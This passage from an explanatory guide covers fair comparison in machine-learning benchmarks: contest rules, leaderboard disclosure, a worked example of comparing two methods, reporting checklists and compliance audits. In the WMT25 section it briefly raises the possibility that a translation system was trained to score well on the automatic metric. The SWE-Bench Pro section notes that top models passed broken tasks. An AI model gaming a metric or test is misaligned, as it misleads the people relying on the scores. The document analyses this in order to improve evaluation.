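WMT (2026) defined the size limit more exactly, covering two cases that the 2025 rules hadn't mentioned. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word, now counts at its full size, and an ensemble counts as the combined size of its members. Entrants must also fill in a questionnaire about their model for the organisers to accept the system.

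The size limit doesn't restrict what a model does when it translates. Some systems produce several candidate translations and submit the one that an automatic metric rates highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that use such re-ranking, and said that human judgments would replace it.

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that a constrained system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair. Human judges placed it considerably lower, although it remained the best constrained system. Either re-ranking or training a model to score well on the metric could produce such a gap. For 2026, the organisers planned to have people judge nearly every system and to publish no automatic ranking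 beforehand.

### Rules in speech, hardware and materials science

NIST, the US standards institute, uses two training conditions in its speaker-recognition evaluations, where systems decide whether two recordings contain the same voice. In the fixed condition, teams may train only on listed recordings. In the open condition, they may add others but have to describe them. Readers can compare different teams' methods in the fixed condition, and if a team enters both, they can see how much the added recordings help its system. The fixed condition depends on the teams' honesty, since they train the systems themselves.

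MLPerf Training, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how quickly computers can train a model to a target accuracy. Entrants in the closed division all train the same model and may change only certain settings, so the results mainly reflect hardware and software. The open division lets them change the model. Before publication, entrants review each other's code. This is a stronger check than an entrant's own declaration, because competitors have the expertise and motive to find violations. During the review, entrants may also adopt a rival's better settings, which reduces the advantage of a company that can afford more tuning.

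Matbench Discovery ranks models that predict whether crystals are stable. Compliant models may train only on data from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated properties, while non-compliant models may use much larger collections. Developers can enter the same architecture in both categories. Readers can then see the best available predictions without mistaking the effect of more data for a better architecture.

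### Disclosure marks and audit trails

Papers with Code collected scores from published papers for thousands of benchmarks. On its ImageNet leaderboard, a tick marked systems that had used extra training data. The tick was easy to add to old results because nobody had to retrain anything, but it didn't show how much extra data was used. A system trained on a few thousand extra images would have received the same tick as one trained on Google's 300 million. Meta, which owned the site, shut it down in July 2025, so many papers now cite leaderboards that are no longer online.

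When a leaderboard marks systems that used extra data, readers take a missing mark as evidence that a system used none. A missing mark can therefore be worse than no marks at all, as in the case of CoCa. RobustBench's flag and the leakage flags on other leaderboards have the same weakness when they rely on developers' declarations.

Ganhotra wants coding leaderboards to publish more than a score. His rule is "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which would include the results of any manual review, the unstated requirements in the tests, and the steps taken against leakage. SWE-Bench Pro shows the need for such a record. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation in July, after a review found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

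The best score on those public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if the top model solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders couldn't remove the broken ones and recalculate the scores.

### Strict and open tracks

A strict track can support a claim about a method because it rules out some other explanations for a high score. But the stricter the track, the less its entries may resemble the systems people use. In ImageNet's 2014 detection contest, six teams appear in the provided-data results and about twice as many in the external-data results. Most of the external-data entries were simply pretrained on ImageNet's own classification images, which was becoming standard practice. A method that worked best without this pretraining might have lost its advantage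 once everyone used it.

Organisers can update a strict track to match current practice, but this may make it harder to tell why a system won. WMT's constrained track now admits modern language models, so readers can no longer tell from its results whether a system won because of its data or its method. BabyLM has kept its limits on training text and still attracts entries, partly because the contest is about learning from little data.

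An open track shows the best available performance but little about what produced it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall at WMT in 2025, winning in 14 language pairs. That result helps someone choosing a translation system, but a researcher can't tell from it which part of Google's data, training or model made the difference.

Organisers can learn more from the two tracks by having the same teams enter both, much as ARC Prize now tests the same model with two harnesses. Few teams do this voluntarily. Of the 17 team names in ImageNet's 2014 detection results, only UvA-Euvision appears in both tracks.

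## How to write a fair comparison

Contest organisers can rarely get a team to enter both a strict and an open track, but researchers can run both comparisons in their own papers. Suppose they have developed an image classifier, method B, and want to know whether it improves on an older one, method A. Each method can use extra training data and test-time augmentation. The scores below are invented percentages of correct answers.

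| | Method A | Method B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80.0 | 81.0 | +1.0 |
| With extra data | 83.0 | 82.5 | −0.5 |
| With test-time augmentation | 81.0 | 82.2 | +1.2 |
| With both | 83.8 | 83.5 | −0.3 |

Three summaries of this table are all arithmetically right:

- B is 3.5 points ahead (83.5 − 80.0), if B has both additions and A has neither.
- B is 1.0 point ahead (81.0 − 80.0), if both methods are plain.
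- B is 0.3 points behind (83.5 − 83.8), if both methods have both additions.

The 3.5-point difference is what a user of plain A would gain by switching to B with both additions. But the same user would gain 3.8 points by keeping A and adopting the additions, so the difference is no reason to prefer B. The other two comparisons are like-for-like, and they disagree because extra data raises A by 3.0 points and B by only 1.5.

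Selective reporting is still possible when the conditions match. B's developers could publish only the third row, A's supporters could publish only the second, and each group would have a like-for-like comparison in its favour. Researchers should therefore choose the main comparison before they see the scores, and publish the other rows as well.

### The procedure

1. State the claim and the comparison that would support it.
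2. List the full condition of each system.
3. Choose the smallest set of runs that supports the claim.
4. Tune the baseline with as much effort as the new method.
5. Report both systems with and without the additions.
6. Add uncertainty and cost.
7. Word the conclusion to cover only the conditions tested.

A claim about B's method might be that B classifies images more accurately than A when both learn only from the benchmark's own training images. That claim needs the plain row. A claim that B is the best system available needs the bottom row, and a claim that B is better both with and without additions needs both rows.

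The list of conditions for A and B includes the training images, recipe, image resolution and number of altered copies. Language models need a longer list, which should include how the evaluator marks the answers. Verma scored one fixed set of answers to school mathematics problems with three rules for finding the final number in the text, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. Verma also cites a study by Pape and colleagues in which changing only the inference engine, the software that runs the model, changed one model's score on the same benchmark by up to 16.6 points.

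A shared condition can also be too easy to show a difference between two systems. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct option. When the test's makers later required them to pick every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

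Test-time augmentation needs no retraining, so the researchers can fill all eight cells of the table by training four kinds of network: A and B, each with and without extra data. The top and bottom rows alone would show that B loses its lead, but not why. The middle rows require only extra testing, and they show that extra data lowers B's lead by 1.5 points while test-time augmentation raises it by 0.2.

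The researchers might give each method 20 tuning trials on validation images, and repeat the search when they add extra data because the best settings may change. In *REFORMS*, a reporting checklist for science that uses machine learning, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) warn that a baseline may be weak if it is selected by a different procedure from the new method, which would make the new method's apparent benefit misleading.

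Giving both systems the same number of trials at the end doesn't make the total effort equal, because B's developers have been adjusting it since they began. They can at least disclose that earlier work. NAAIMES asks evaluators who refine a test protocol to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A similar log would show how much work went into B.

**Uncertainty.** Suppose the researchers train each kind of network five times, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs. The 95% interval for each lead is then

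lead ± 2.31 · 0.3 · √(2/5) = lead ± 0.44

where 2.31 is the usual multiplier for two groups of five runs. B's plain lead is between 0.6 and 1.4 points, so it is unlikely to be luck. With both additions, the interval runs from −0.7 to +0.1, and the researchers can't tell which method is ahead. They can still say that the additions help A more. B's lead falls by 1.3 points between the top and bottom rows, and the interval for that fall is 0.7 to 1.9.

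These intervals cover variation between training runs but not the choice of test images. If the test set has 10,000 images and exactly one of the two methods is right on each of 600 images, the choice of images adds about half a point of uncertainty either way. B's plain lead would still hold after accounting for both sources of error. The number of comparisons also matters. Huang accepts an ordinary interval for one pair of systems named in advance, but requires anyone claiming a winner among many systems to report the whole set of comparisons and how they controlled errors across it.

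Test-time augmentation that averages predictions over ten copies of each image takes about ten times as much computation as a single prediction. With extra data, A scores 83.0% on a single prediction, and test-time augmentation adds only 0.8 points. Columns for training hours and predictions per image would let readers judge whether the gain is worth the extra computation.

The abstract could fairly say: "Without additions, B scored 1.0 point higher than A (81.0% against 80.0%); with extra data and test-time augmentation for both, B scored 0.3 points lower (83.5% against 83.8%), which is within the variation between training runs." If the researchers mention the 3.5-point gap between B with additions and A without them, they should add that the same additions raise A by 3.8 points. They can recommend B to people who have no extra data, but they should not call it the new state of the art.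 Verma advises reading any such result together with its conditions, because the number means little without them.

### When a score is missing

Researchers often can't fill every cell. What they may claim then depends on which cell is empty and why.

| Problem | What to run | What to leave blank | What not to claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can rerun the baseline | The new method in every condition for which the baseline has a published score | The baseline's other conditions | That the new method wins in those conditions, or that the baseline was well tuned |
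| The extra data is private | Both methods on public data, and both on the private data if its owners run the test | The baseline on private data, if outsiders run the test | That the method explains a lead obtained with private data |
| A model is available only through a closed API | All models on the same tasks at about the same time, at several levels of reasoning effort | The model's training data and recipe, and any score without them | That a training method caused the lead |
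| A published score has an unstated condition | The new method in each plausible condition | The condition, marked "not stated" | A single figure for the lead |

If a baseline can't be rerun, a blank cell with a reason, such as "not run, code unavailable", is more useful than an estimated score. Suppose A's code is lost and only its plain score of 80.0 survives. The additions raise B by 2.5 points to 83.5, so the researchers might assume the same gain for A and enter 82.5. B would then appear to keep its one-point lead, when in fact A would have scored 83.8 and won. The estimate assumes that the additions help both systems equally, which is one of the things the comparison is supposed to test.

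The owners of a private dataset have little excuse for leaving a cell empty, since they can train A on the data themselves, although others will have to take the result on trust. Outsiders may train A on a public substitute instead, but that score belongs in a separate row.

When a model is tested through a closed API, the test date is part of the test conditions, because the model can change under the same name, as Claude Fable 5 did. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for language models in software engineering, recommends reporting the exact model version, the date and time, the number of runs, the stopping rule, and the tokens used.

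Evaluators can compare a model's results across inference settings without access to its weights. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra at five levels of reasoning effort, with eight runs per task at each level, and reported time and cost alongside two kinds of score. At low effort, the model fully passed 23.61% of attempts, with an average time of 3.08 minutes and an average cost of $1.32 per attempt. These results can support claims about the model at a given setting, but not about what its training contributed.

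Suppose an old paper gives system A's score as 81.0 and doesn't say whether A used test-time augmentation, which averages predictions over altered copies of each image. System B scores 81.0 without augmentation and 82.2 with it. B therefore ties A if A didn't use augmentation and leads by 1.2 points if it did. A fair comparison gives B's lead as 0 to 1.2 points and explains that it depends on whether A used augmentation.

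A fair comparison also labels its assumptions. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, records separately what each paper documents, what its released code does, and how the auditors resolved any gap or conflict. It treats any setting the auditors supplied as their own choice, which may not be the only correct reading of the benchmark.

Reports of language-model results often omit the evaluation conditions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) collected 89 harness set-ups from 61 published sources to find out how much computation evaluators normally allow. Its entries for one SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard and for Alibaba's report on Qwen 3.6 Plus list no limits on computation.

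### What checklists require

The best-known checklist in the field belongs to NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference. NeurIPS (2021) introduced the present version, drawing on an earlier reproducibility checklist, and it now rejects papers that omit the list without sending them to reviewers. Several items in the NeurIPS guidelines for 2026 bear on fair comparison:

- The claims in the abstract and introduction should match the results and how far they can be expected to generalise.
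- Authors should say how they chose their hyperparameters.
- They should say whether they provide what others need to reproduce the main results, which include the baselines as well as the new method.
- Error bars should come with an explanation of what varies, such as the starting values or the test split.
- Authors should disclose whether the project used more computation than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs.

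No checklist item covers reporting scores with and without additions, or tuning systems equally. Authors may also answer "no" if they give a reason, and NeurIPS lets them leave out error bars if calculating them would take too much computation. A paper that announced B's 3.5-point gain could therefore complete the checklist honestly, provided a reviewer didn't object to the claim itself. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to language-processing conferences, bases its checklist largely on the one from NeurIPS.

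*REFORMS* comes closer to what a fair comparison needs. Its 32 items include justifying the baselines, detailing the hyperparameter tuning, explaining how the final model was selected, and reporting uncertainty estimates. But it is meant for studies that use machine learning to answer a scientific question, such as how predictable people's lives are. It does not cover papers that propose a new method, although Kapoor and colleagues think parts of it could help with such papers.

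The other standard with a directly relevant item, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), is also specialised. It covers AI companies' reports on whether their models could assist with chemical or biological weapons, and one of its criteria is whether a report gives results from ablations or alternative test conditions.

More general proposals concentrate on disclosure. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) offers a questionnaire about how an evaluation works, and *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short standard summary. A survey of coding and security research, *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026), proposes that authors list the model version, fine-tuning data, harness, retries, tokens, cost and human help. It argues that reviewers could then identify which of these produced a gain. This is too optimistic, because a complete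 list of the settings for A and B would show that only B had extra data, but not that the same data would have helped A twice as much.

### How well researchers comply

Documentation has improved a great deal, though checklists may have contributed little to this. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading conferences for seven items, including code, data, hardware and experimental set-up. The share of experimental papers with at least five of the seven rose from 8% in 2014 to 43% in 2024.

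Documentation improved faster after a conference introduced a checklist in only 15 of 35 cases (seven items at five conferences). That is no better than chance, so it doesn't suggest that checklists caused the rise. The NeurIPS result is more encouraging, since five of its seven items improved faster afterwards. The largest change was in hardware descriptions, which had been rising by 0.8 percentage points a year and then rose by 11.7. None of the seven items covers the fairness of baselines, so the study can't show whether comparisons improved.

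A completed checklist is also weak evidence of what researchers did. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) says that the NeurIPS list "verifies intention, not execution", and that someone who had invented their results could fill it in just as easily. A statement that the baseline received equal tuning is also weak evidence unless the researchers publish the logs.

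Compliance is much worse for published language-model scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic setting was missing, such as the temperature or maximum output length. Some settings may have been lost when contributors copied results into the database the study used. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so there was no other score to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

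Two smaller audits looked at the original documents. In one, Reed and colleagues compared three company reports from spring 2025 with the *STREAM* criteria and found seven that none of the reports met, including a full account of how the testers had prompted and set up the model. The reports came out before the standard, so the gaps reflect ordinary practice rather than noncompliance.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) found two scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified, about ten points apart, and after an afternoon's reading couldn't tell which to cite. This led to their study, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, which scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their tests. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older kinds of benchmark averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models. A single auditor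 did the scoring, and some decisions were debatable. For example, the original SWE-bench paper got zero for its harness, although it had tested models without an agent.

### Mistakes a reader or reviewer can spot

Many unfair comparisons are visible in the paper itself:

- No row of the results table contains the gain announced in the abstract. B's 3.5 points appear only when a reader subtracts a number in one row from a number in another.
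- The ablations cover only the new method. They may prove that extra data helps B, but A never had the chance to use it.
- The baseline's scores have a citation where the new method's have error bars. The authors probably copied them from an older paper.
- The paper describes a hyperparameter search for the new method and "default settings" for the baseline.
- The error bars have no definition. With five runs, the standard deviation is more than twice the standard error of the mean, so the same results can look noisy or precise.
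- A blank in the extra-data column is treated as "none" when the original source didn't say.
- The number of test questions is missing. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi call this "silent subsetting". Testing on part of an expensive benchmark is reasonable, but the authors have to say which part.
- The version of the marking software is missing. For agents, the marker is often a program, and a small change to it can move every score.

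A reviewer who can request only one more experiment should usually ask for the baseline to be run with all of the new system's additions. In the invented example, the baseline scores 83.8 with those additions, which turns the new system's 3.5-point lead into a 0.3-point deficit.
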